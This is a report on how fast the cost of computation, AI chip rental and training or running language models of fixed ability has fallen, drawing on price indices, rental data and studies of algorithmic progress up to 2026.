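Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the approach to 2022. They matched the SPEC scores of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, with the chips' prices at release, and adjusted those prices to 2021 dollars with the GDP deflator. They also used an existing dataset of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that now do most machine-learning work. Their paper gives its rates in base-10 logarithms. Converted to ordinary yearly falls, they are:

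| Period | CPUs, average of four tests | GPUs | Official chip index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–05 | 36% | no data | 6% |
| 2005–15 | 19% | 28% (from 2006) | 5% |
| 2015–22 | 3% | 17% | 3% |

These figures do not exactly continue Nordhaus's series, because they cover the price of a chip and not of a whole computer with its running costs. The official index is also an imperfect match because it includes wafers and heat sinks. Even so, the slowdown is too large to dismiss. Around 2004, engineers could no longer fit more transistors on a chip without using more power. Clock speeds stalled, and makers began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip.

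Extra cores help with work that can be divided up, but much less with a single task. In the four SPEC tests, the cost of running many tasks at once fell from 2015 to 2022 by 11% a year for whole-number arithmetic and 9% for decimal arithmetic. The cost of finishing one decimal-arithmetic task quickly rose by about 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have pushed up the price of chips that are good at such work, and pandemic shortages may have added to the increase. The 3% average combines these moderate declines with the steep increase. Machine learning divides well into parallel tasks, so the cost of running many tasks at once is the better guide to its costs.

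How fast computation as a whole got cheaper depends on how much of it had moved to GPUs, and nobody has good data on that. Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. They found that the combined cost fell by about 4% a year from 2015 if GPUs did 5% of the work by 2022, and by 17% a year if they did half.

The same paper also tracks the price of renting Amazon's cloud computers in the UK to the end of 2022. Adjusted for inflation and improvements in hardware, the price fell fastest around late 2013, when competitors entered the market, and more slowly after the middle of the decade.

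### What a cost per operation omits

Nordhaus priced only computing power. Some of his formulas account for memory, but he left out the cost and benefits of software, programming languages and network connections. When Chwelos studied what mattered to computer users in 1999, the top six features were performance, compatibility, memory, network connectivity, standard components and the operating system. Of these, Nordhaus could trace only performance and memory back more than a few decades.

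Communication between processors matters most for large jobs. IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer had a list price of $50 million, or about $30,000 for each billion operations per second. Nordhaus estimated that this was about ten times the price of the same speed in IBM's personal computers. Buyers might pay more because thousands of separate desktops cannot easily share one big simulation. Desktop prices may therefore understate the cost per operation of a large job on a single problem, such as training a large model.

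The benchmarks also don't represent ordinary computer use well. SPEC included a problem in quantum physics, which Nordhaus suggests home users probably don't run, and none of the tests weights its tasks by their economic importance. He found somewhat slower growth with WorldBench, a test built on ordinary office programs. From 1992 to 2002, computing power per real dollar grew at a log rate of 0.52 a year on that test, compared with 0.62 on his own measure.

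New uses create an error in the opposite direction. No number of clerks could have produced a medical scan in 1900, so its price was in effect infinite. An index that links old tasks to new ones leaves out the drop in price when such a task first becomes possible. Nordhaus therefore thinks the true fall was, if anything, larger than he estimated.

Finally, the cost per operation does not measure how useful the operations were. By Nordhaus's estimate, the computing power available per hour worked in the United States rose from the equivalent of a thousandth of a clerk in 1900 to about a trillion clerks in 2005, but Americans did not become a trillion times better at work that required arithmetic. People do the most valuable calculations first and add less valuable ones as the price drops, so Nordhaus expects the value of an extra operation to have fallen about as fast as its cost. Coyle and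 Hampton similarly argue that computing power is not what holds back productivity in businesses today, and that firms more often lack the skills and organisation to use it.

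## How fast are AI chips and rented computing time getting cheaper?

Since 2023, the price of computation on newly bought AI chips has fallen by about a third a year after inflation, nearly twice the 17% annual decline that Coyle and Hampton found for graphics processors from 2015 to 2022. The newer estimate is from Epoch AI, which divides the total speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, or by 45% a year without the inflation adjustment.

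Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the real annual growth rate is 36% to 66%. Earlier work by Marius Hobbhahn and co-authors found a doubling about every two years, or 41% a year. That is within Epoch's range, so the new figure is only weak evidence that progress has sped up.

The growth was also very uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, to its successor, Blackwell. One change of generation is weak evidence of a trend, but a longer comparison shows the same rate. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which is also growth of 49% a year over nine years.

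Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49% as the current rate in November 2026, but that figure is based on sales data that end in December 2025, so it does not reflect the sharp rise in hardware prices during 2026.

### Speed on paper and speed in use

Epoch measures a chip's performance as its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. On this measure, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores the same as one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. A developer who can switch to 8-bit numbers without harming the model gets twice as many operations from the second chip, but Epoch's measure doesn't count that gain.

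Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures performance with 32-bit numbers throughout, as does the hardware series that Poleg compares with wages. This makes chips from different years easier to compare, but newer chips often run faster in less precise formats. A 32-bit series can therefore understate progress for AI while being about right for scientific simulations that need 32-bit precision.

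Peak speed is also hard to reach. To generate text, a chip must repeatedly read a model's parameters from memory, so it often waits for memory. Large training runs spread the work over thousands of chips, which wait for each other. An opinion article, NDTV's *Nvidia's Costlier AI Chips May Force Silicon Valley To Learn From China*, quotes an unnamed founder of an AI chip startup claiming that AI companies use less than 15% of their chips' theoretical capacity. The founder has an obvious interest in saying so. At 15%, each operation would cost nearly seven times as much as the chip's specifications imply.

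If chips always fell short of their rated speed by the same proportion, the rate of progress would not change, but the shortfall seems to be shrinking. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The work available per unit of rated speed therefore rose about 1.8-fold. SemiAnalysis claims a much larger gain, with Blackwell chips generating 30 times as many tokens per second on leading models as Hopper chips did a year earlier. Some of that gain may come from software, because the two measurements are a year apart.

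The price depends on the buyer too. By Epoch's figures, Google's TPU v6e chip delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. But Epoch prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and outside customers usually rent them at a markup. Chinese buyers pay more because of American export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* cites a Financial Times report that a system of B300 chips sold for about $600,000 internationally and $2.8 million in China. At Epoch's rate of progress, a price 4.7 times as high puts the Chinese buyer almost four years behind in performance per dollar.

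### What an hour of computing costs

Most users of large AI chips pay by the hour. For the owner, the cost of an hour in which the chip is doing useful work is

(depreciation + cost of capital + operations + hosting) / utilisation + electricity

Depreciation spreads the purchase price over the chip's useful life. The cost of capital is the interest on borrowed money, or the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Hosting is the cost of a building with enough power and cooling equipment. Utilisation is the share of hours the chip is busy, which matters because the owner also pays fixed costs for idle hours.

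The formula in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) covers depreciation, maintenance and electricity but omits the cost of capital, which is substantial for expensive equipment. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) includes the cost of capital and estimates that a $285,000 eight-chip server costs $2.40 per chip for each hour of use, excluding electricity. The estimate ranges from $1.90 at 90% utilisation to $3.40 at 50%.

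Nvidia's B200 is a more recent example. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports a retailer's quote of $600,000 for an eight-chip system with networking hardware, or $75,000 per chip. A rack of 72 related Blackwell chips draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, or about 1.8 kW per chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The rates below for capital, operations, hosting, utilisation and electricity come from *Who Pays for Thinking?*, and the 30% allowance for cooling and other power losses is the low end of the range in *Beyond Benchmarks*.

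| Cost | Calculation | Dollars per busy hour |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $75,000 over five years | 1.71 |
| Cost of capital | 9.33% a year, repaid in equal instalments | 0.51 |
| Operations, such as staff and repairs | 3.5% of the purchase price a year | 0.30 |
| Hosting | $150 a month per kW, for 1.8 kW | 0.37 |
| Idle time | Dividing the costs above by 0.7 | 1.24 |
| Electricity | 1.8 kW × 1.3 × $0.15 per kWh | 0.35 |
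| Total | | 4.48 |

The first four items are the costs of a chip that is always busy, and the fifth adds the cost of it sitting idle 30% of the time. The total excludes the small amount of power an idle chip draws. Electricity makes up 8% of the total, so doubling its price would add only 35 cents.

Utilisation matters much more. An hour of work costs $6.13 if the chip is busy half the time and $3.56 if it is busy 90% of the time. The chip's assumed life also matters. Bizety's *GPU Depreciation* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave spreads the cost of its chips over six years, while its competitor Nebius uses four. In the B200 example, the cost would be $4.06 an hour with a six-year life and $5.11 with a four-year life. The longer assumption looked more reasonable by 2026, when CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100 chips into 2029, nine years after their launch.

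### Rents fell for two and a half years, then rose

The cost to the owner is not necessarily what customers pay. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a history of H100 rents. These are the typical ranges for what appear to be one-year contracts, in dollars per chip-hour:

| Period | H100 rent |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 |
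| First quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 |

The middle of the range fell by 44% from early 2023 to October 2025, then rose by 41% in six months.

Other data also show that rents rose in 2026, but by different amounts. An index by Silicon Data, cited in UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, shows the H100 renting for just under $2 an hour in January and nearly $3 in August. Two reports on prices collected by another data company, Ornn, give different increases for the year to October. Asianet Newsable reports 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, while a Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), reports 54% and 143%, and only 9% for the older A100.

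Sellers' announcements also show prices rising. Gopal and Jayaprakash's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reported that Nebius would raise its rates for selected Nvidia chips by 17–21% in October 2026, its second increase in three months. The H100 went from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour and the B200 from $7.15 to $8.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that customers renewing long contracts for Hopper chips were paying up to twice their original rate. That figure is a maximum, and Nvidia benefits when investors believe its chips hold their value.

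H100 rents therefore probably rose by between a third and a half during 2026. But Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median posted rent for the oldest group of chips he tracks fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026.

### Why the indices disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from mixing hourly rentals with negotiated contracts that last for years. SemiAnalysis explains that providers change their posted hourly rates only occasionally, so changes in demand first affect how many chips are free. Its composite index, which combines posted and contract prices, stayed at about $2.80 for the H100 from late 2025 to March 2026, even as one-year contracts became much more expensive. From February, hourly rental was sold out, so customers looking for a chip could not get one at the posted rate.

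Rental prices also depend on the seller. *AquiLLM* (2026) lists H100 prices from providers' websites in September 2026, at about $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialists and $7 to $11 from Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. An average across sellers can therefore change with the mix of sellers, even if none of them changes its price. Sarı's median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 in two years, but most of the chips in that group had barely reached the market at the start, so the increase reflects better chips as well as higher rents.

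Economists had faced these problems in ordinary cloud computing. As Zhu recounts, David Byrne and co-authors (2021) built hedonic indices for Amazon Web Services' computing and database products, and a matched-model index for its storage. Diane Coyle and David Nguyen (2018) had too few observations for a regression, so they divided Amazon's prices by a performance unit called the EC2 compute unit. Sawyer and O'Bryan (2023), at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, tried hedonic models for the producer price index of cloud services, measuring quality by either a provider's own performance benchmark or the processors' features. They presented the work as an exploration of what the bureau might do later.

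Even a hedonic index would have shown little of the shortage in early 2026, because a regression on posted prices doesn't account for whether anything is available at those prices.

### The same prices in goods and in hours of work

Inflation and wage growth matter more for the price of an existing chip than for the price of computation. The table below assumes consumer prices rise 3% a year, close to the rate implicit in Epoch's adjustment, and wages rise 4%. The purchase prices are Epoch's, and the rents are the midpoints of SemiAnalysis's ranges.

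| Comparison | Nominal change | Relative to consumer prices | Relative to wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, from an H100 in early 2023 to a GB300 in late 2025 | −63% | −66% | −67% |
| Buying an H100, early 2023 to late 2025 | −13% | −20% | −22% |
| Renting an H100, first half of 2023 to April 2026 | −21% | −28% | −30% |

In April 2026, even after the spring increase, a worker needed 30% fewer hours of work to pay for renting an H100 than in early 2023. In October 2025, a worker had needed only about half as many hours as in early 2023. The hours needed therefore rose by about 38% between October and April.

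### How rents can rise while chips improve

The rent on an old chip depends on what its work is worth today. If a new chip does three times as much work as an H100 and rents for $6 an hour, an H100 is worth about $2 an hour. If demand pushes the new chip's rent up to $9, the H100 is worth $3, even though neither chip's speed or purchase price has changed. Performance per dollar of list price can still improve while rents rise, because it depends on what chipmakers charge for new hardware.

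Renters can avoid part of the increase by switching to a faster chip. At Nebius' October prices, a B200 costs 1.9 times as much per hour as an H100, so it is cheaper for any job it finishes in less than 53% of the time an H100 would take.

High rents should also encourage cloud companies to buy new chips until rents come down. In 2026, these companies had trouble bringing enough new chips into service. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors, as the limits on AI chip production in 2025. SemiAnalysis reports that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for common types of server memory reached four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their memory costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned projects, which kept new chips off the rental market.

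Server prices continued to rise. In August, large customers learned that many Nvidia-based servers shipping from early 2027 would cost over 15% more, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia customers face AI server price hikes of more than 15%*. By November, AI server prices had risen 20–30%, and manufacturers were asking for up to 45% more on some orders that customers had already signed, the Financial Times found, according to TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices*. The trading firm XTX sued Dell, which it says sought an extra $62 million to $70 million on a deal worth about $549 million, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI server buyers face surprise price hikes after signing contracts*. Dell disputes the claims.

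If these increases make servers cost 25% more, a year's improvement in operations per dollar shrinks from 49% to 19%. An hour in the B200 example then costs 90 cents more.

Limited power pushes rents up mainly by delaying new capacity that would compete with the old. CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of power in August 2026 but only 1.5 gigawatts in operation, according to Tom's Hardware. Many older data centres supply about 20 kW to a rack and cool it with air, so they cannot house Blackwell racks, which need liquid cooling and six times as much power. This gives owners a reason to keep A100s running in the old buildings, which by itself would hold rents down by adding to supply.

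Rising demand probably started the increase in H100 rents. Rents reached their lowest point in October 2025, and SemiAnalysis found demand strengthening late that year, before memory prices jumped in January 2026. Shortages of memory and power then kept supply from catching up. How much of the increase came from demand and how much from the shortages is unknown, and the Ornn rental data cannot separate the two.

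Meanwhile, token prices fell by nearly 60% between May and November, according to Kress. A cloud customer paying by the token could therefore see prices drop while the company serving them paid more for each hour of chip time.

People who wanted to run a model on their own hardware faced higher prices. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, launched at about $8,565 in March 2025 and cost $16,000 by August 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. Someone earning $40 an hour would have had to work 214 hours to buy the card at launch and 400 hours in August 2026, or about 380 if their pay had grown by 4% a year.

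## How fast is the cost of training a model of fixed ability falling?

Reproducing an old model gets cheaper in two ways. Better chips lower the price of each operation. Better training methods and data lower the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance, which researchers call an improvement in algorithmic efficiency. The cost of training is the price multiplied by the number, so the log rates add:

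yearly fall in training cost = yearly fall in price per operation + yearly fall in operations needed

Image recognition is a good worked example because separate figures exist for all three terms. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a classifier to label photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, with 93% accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. That is a log rate of 0.92 a year. Operations per dollar on AI chips doubled about every two years, which adds 0.35. The sum is 1.27, a 3.6-fold fall each year or a 161-fold fall over four years. At that rate, the cost of training such a classifier would have fallen from about $1,100 in 2017 to about $7 in 2021. The actual cost in 2021 was about $5.

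Language models are harder to measure. Estimates of how fast their algorithmic efficiency improves run from about 3-fold a year to about 60-fold.

### Where the estimates come from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using tests of how well each model predicts the next piece of a text. They began with a scaling law, a formula for how prediction error shrinks as models grow and read more:

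error = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. The researchers then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with a model's publication date, and estimated how fast those factors had to grow to explain why newer models beat older ones of the same size. They found the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: about 5 to 14 months), which is a nearly 3-fold drop each year.

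The formula assumes that everyone publishing at the same time has equally good methods, which is plainly false. The estimate comes out too low if the groups with the best methods also train the biggest models, because some of the gain from better methods is then attributed to size. It comes out too high if the best methods belong to groups with small budgets. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review written by one of the paper's co-authors, concedes that this criticism, made by Parker Whitfill, is potentially devastating because the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The review also gives a much wider interval of 1.5- to 64-fold a year, recalculated with newer data.

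The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores, which reflect some post-training as well. They put 179 models on a single scale of ability by combining results from 38 benchmarks, and then fitted

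ability = k × ln(operations) + b

where k is how much ability extra computation buys and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the operations needed for a fixed ability fall by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Their central values are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which give about 6-fold a year.

The estimate is uncertain because k is hard to measure. Measuring it requires models that differ in size but share the same training recipe, and the study used only twelve, from three generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 models imply that cost falls 4-fold a year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is 1- to 50-fold.

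*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measures the decline more directly. Scher works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher picked out the models that reached the score with less training computation than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. In data from March 2023 to September 2025, the computation needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

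The individual trend lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, so their average is only a rough guide. Some lines are based on just two models, which can produce extreme results. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the computation. A line through those two points would imply a 244 million-fold fall in a year. The method also selects the model that appears to have used the least computation, so one underestimate can determine a whole trend. Errors of this kind raised the estimate in an early version of the analysis to 200-fold.

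A reader argued in a comment under Scher's post that newer models also do better because their developers train with popular benchmarks in mind. But the reader accepted that 3-fold was too low for catching up, and forecast a fall of about 13-fold for one high score over the year to September 2026. Scher forecast 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. The median is a better figure to use than the average, because it stayed at 16-fold when Scher removed two models that the reader suspected were distorting the results, while the average fell to 44-fold.

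The table adds a log rate of 0.37 to each estimate to account for cheaper chips. This rate corresponds to 45% yearly growth in operations per dollar, before adjusting for inflation. The last column shows how long the cost of repeating a $100 million training run would take to fall to $100,000.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in operations needed | Log rate with cheaper chips | Years from $100 million to $100,000 |
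|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.47 | 4.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.16 | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI, reviewer's guess | 10-fold | 2.67 | 2.6 |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 3.14 | 2.2 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 4.47 | 1.5 |

Epoch's reviewer gives the 10-fold guess an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, and says the number might change from day to day. Several other estimates are around 3- or 4-fold, including a guess of 4-fold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is a coincidence, because some of the figures are about training and others are about the cost of running a model.

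### Why catching up is cheaper

Much of the gap between 3-fold and 16-fold comes from asking different questions. One is how much further better methods will take a laboratory at the frontier, and the other is how much it costs a follower to reach a level somebody else has already reached. The second is usually more relevant to diffusion.

Developers who follow a leader save money partly because they know the ability can be achieved. If the leader has published its methods or its staff have changed jobs, followers may also know roughly how to achieve it and can avoid some failed approaches. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", may save more. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance on language tasks with 3% of the training computation. Developers can also use a teacher to write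 or improve training text for later models.

Distillation does much less to advance the frontier, because it needs an existing model as a teacher. If the largest model so far was trained with 10^25 operations, distillation can make its abilities cheaper to copy, but it won't give the best laboratory a way past them. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate because they wanted to relate ability to the computation in a model's final training run, and a teacher's computation can distort that relationship. Scher objects that followers will use whatever models exist, so a measure of catching up should include distilled models. Scher is right about diffusion, provided that followers can get access to a good teacher, which its owner can refuse unless the model's weights are open.

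Higher running costs also offset some of the savings in training. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training computation and did better on the tests. But it was more expensive to use because it reasons at length, producing many more tokens per answer. Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic misuse, since running a model through a single task usually costs very little. That is plausible for a short task, but much less so for an attack that runs many copies of a model for weeks.

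### Large models gained more than small ones

All these estimates assume that an improvement in methods reduces the compute needed to reach a given ability by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small language models with and without the main innovations of recent years.

Most innovations saved less than half the computation. Their savings also overlapped, so combining them delivered a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the individual savings. Even with generous allowances for factors the experiments did not cover, such as better data, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 at small scales. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain.

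One change, the move from LSTMs to transformers, saved more computation at higher levels of performance. LSTMs are an older design that processes text one token at a time. Around 2017 researchers began replacing them with transformers, the design behind almost all of today's language models. In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both curves to about 10^22 operations, the scale of notable models in 2023, and estimated that switching to early transformers alone reduced the computation needed 352-fold at that scale. They attributed a further 3.7-fold reduction to a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more text, and 2.6-fold to everything else. The combined reduction is about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold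 a year.

Developers who train small models have gained far less from better algorithms than the big laboratories have. For a model trained with 10^16 operations, the gain over a decade could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law.

The historical 3-fold rate is a weak guide to what someone copying a recent transformer will save from now on. Most of the measured progress is relative to an LSTM, and someone already using a transformer can't save anything by switching to one. The efficiency of successive large transformers improves by 63% a year as they grow when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at twice the baseline when measured against a standard transformer.

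These results need confirming on larger models, because the biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of computation. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, which may account for most of the recent gains. Epoch AI notes that progress of 10-fold a year over the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would make the later model's methods a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

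GPT-2 learned from about nine billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Open collections are now vastly larger, and their makers use AI classifiers to pick out the most useful text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the effect of such collections with that of better model designs. Patel and Han say a "naive interpretation" of their result is that most progress from 2019 to 2024 was just better data engineering. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison that suggests data played a smaller role. Most of the older web collections it tested were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although the best new one reportedly gave a 10-fold gain. How much progress comes from data matters for the spread of capabilities because anyone can download an open collection, while a laboratory can keep its own data private.

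### What it costs to train GPT-2 again

Reproductions of old models avoid most of the statistical difficulties, because someone has actually paid for the training. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, according to Pilz and colleagues. That implies the cost fell 3.2-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. However, Mosaic sold training services, so it had an incentive to advertise a low figure.

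GPT-2 has a longer record, mainly because Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has repeatedly trained models of about the same ability and published the code. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures for the original and for a run in January 2026. The 2024 figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, and the October 2025 figure comes from Willison's post *nanochat*, about the project of that name. The project's own description, also titled *nanochat*, later gave a figure of $48.

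| Date | Computing used | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 Google TPU v3 chips for 7 days, at $8 per chip-hour | $43,000 |
| 2024 | Eight H100s for 24 hours, at $28 an hour for all eight | $672 |
| October 2025 | Eight H100s for 12 hours, at about $24 an hour | about $290 |
| January 2026 | Eight H100s for 3 hours, at about $24 an hour | $73 |
| Later in 2026 | Eight H100s for 2 hours, at about $24 an hour | $48 |

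Karpathy describes the drop from $43,000 to $73 as a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The fall was faster toward the end, with the cost dropping 9-fold in roughly the last year and a half. This was partly because Karpathy adopted tricks from modded-nanogpt, a project in which programmers compete to train a small model as fast as possible. Competition like this probably makes the cost of training an old model fall faster.

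We can use the same figures to roughly separate the effect of hardware from that of better methods and data. The January run used 221 times fewer chip-hours than the original, and each chip-hour cost 2.7 times less. According to the manufacturers' specifications, an H100 is about eight times as fast as a TPU v3. If both chips ran at the same share of their rated speed, better methods and data account for the remaining 28-fold reduction in chip-hours, or about 1.6-fold a year. This is well below every central estimate in the earlier table. One small model isn't conclusive, but the work of Gundlach and colleagues would lead us to expect a slow rate at this scale.

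Adjusting for inflation or wage growth hardly changes the result. Over the seven years, US consumer prices rose by roughly 4% a year and hourly pay by roughly 4.5%.

| Measure of the price, 2019 to January 2026 | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars of the day | 590-fold | 2.49-fold |
| Relative to consumer prices | 780-fold | 2.59-fold |
| Relative to wages | 800-fold | 2.60-fold |

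Someone earning $25 an hour in 2019 would have had to work for about ten months to pay for training GPT-2. If their pay rose at that rate, they could pay for the January 2026 run with a little over two hours' work.

Over short periods, chip rental prices affect the cost of training more than inflation does. The $48 run assumes $3 per chip-hour. At Nebius' October 2026 price of $4.50, the same two-hour run would cost $72, almost exactly what the slower January run cost. The nanochat description also lists a price of about $15 using "spot" computing, spare capacity that the provider can take back at any time. Spot pricing saves a patient hobbyist money, but it shouldn't count as technical progress.

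### The newest models cost more

Reproducing old abilities is getting cheaper, but training models with new ones has become more expensive. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million, about 22 times the minimum figure for GPT-3, which came out three years earlier. That works out to growth of about 2.8-fold a year.

The growth in computation leads to much the same answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has increased 4.1-fold a year. If operations per dollar improve by 45% a year, spending on training computation has to rise 2.8-fold a year to sustain that growth. The growth may have slowed recently, since Epoch AI observed in its review that models had improved over the previous year without much increase in training computation.

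A developer with a fixed budget falls further behind the leaders' spending every year, even though the same budget buys abilities it could not buy before. A budget just large enough to match GPT-3 in 2020 would not have covered the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023.

### What the headline figure omits

A published training cost normally covers the computing for one successful run. Somebody also has to pay for several other things:

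- **Experiments and failed runs.** Karpathy's $73 buys a recipe that many people had already tuned. Gundlach and colleagues note that the field took years to learn how best to scale transformers, and they found it nearly impossible to train one at larger batch sizes with an older optimisation method.
- **Staff.** Pilz and colleagues stress that a large training run is a difficult engineering problem, so access to enough chips does not guarantee a good model.
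- **Data.** Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on practice environments for their models. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.
- **Post-training.** Scher's figures mostly count pre-training alone. Scher believes that post-training adds less than 10% for the vast majority of the models, but Grok 4 used much more.
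- **The teacher.** If a teacher costs $100 to train and its student costs $3, the published price of the student's ability is $3. Someone starting with neither model has to spend $103.

Whether a newcomer has to pay these costs depends on what others have released for free. People who retrain GPT-2 download the code and the text, so $48 is close to their full cost. A group trying to match a closed flagship model has neither a published recipe nor the developer's private data, so its total cost could be many times that of the final run.

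## How fast is the cost of running a model of fixed ability falling?

Most users of a capable model pay only to run it. Recent estimates of how fast that cost is falling range from 7% to 92% a year, mostly because researchers hold different things constant.

### Three answers from one price list

Zhu illustrates the problem with a cartoon of three models that enter the market one after another. Here is a simpler invented example, with prices per million tokens and ability on an arbitrary scale.

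| Model | Ability | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $4 | $3.60 |
| B | 2 | $10 | $9 |
| C | 2 | not yet on sale | $2 |

A matched-model index compares the prices of models on sale in both years. A and B each became 10% cheaper, so the index falls by 10%. C has no earlier price, so the index excludes it until the following year.

A fixed-ability price is the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given ability. For ability 2, the cheapest model was first B at $10 and then C at $2, so the price fell 80%. For ability 1, it was first A at $4 and then C at $2, so the price fell 50%. The measured decline therefore depends on the ability threshold, even within this one method.

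A hedonic index uses all five prices. Fitting

ln(price) = a + b × ability + d(year)

by least squares gives b = 0.49, so an extra point of ability multiplies the price by about 1.6. Between the two years d drops by 0.54, a fall of 41%. This is less than 80% partly because the regression gives B's $9 the same weight as C's $2, although buyers who compare prices have little reason to choose B any more.

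A customer who never switches models saves 10%, while one who always switches to the cheapest adequate model saves 50% or 80%. The hedonic figure is roughly what a customer saves by picking at random among models of a given ability.

None of these calculations accounts for how many tokens a job takes. If B needs a million tokens for a job and C needs four million, the lowest cost of the job falls only from $10 to $8.

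### The cheapest model that reaches a given score

Early studies tracked the price per token of the cheapest model above a fixed score. *LLMflation*, a 2024 article from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, estimated that this price was falling tenfold a year. It reports a 1,000-fold drop in three years at a low score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. At a higher score, which GPT-4 was the first to reach, in March 2023, the price had fallen 62-fold. The article acknowledges that some developers may have trained their models on the exam.

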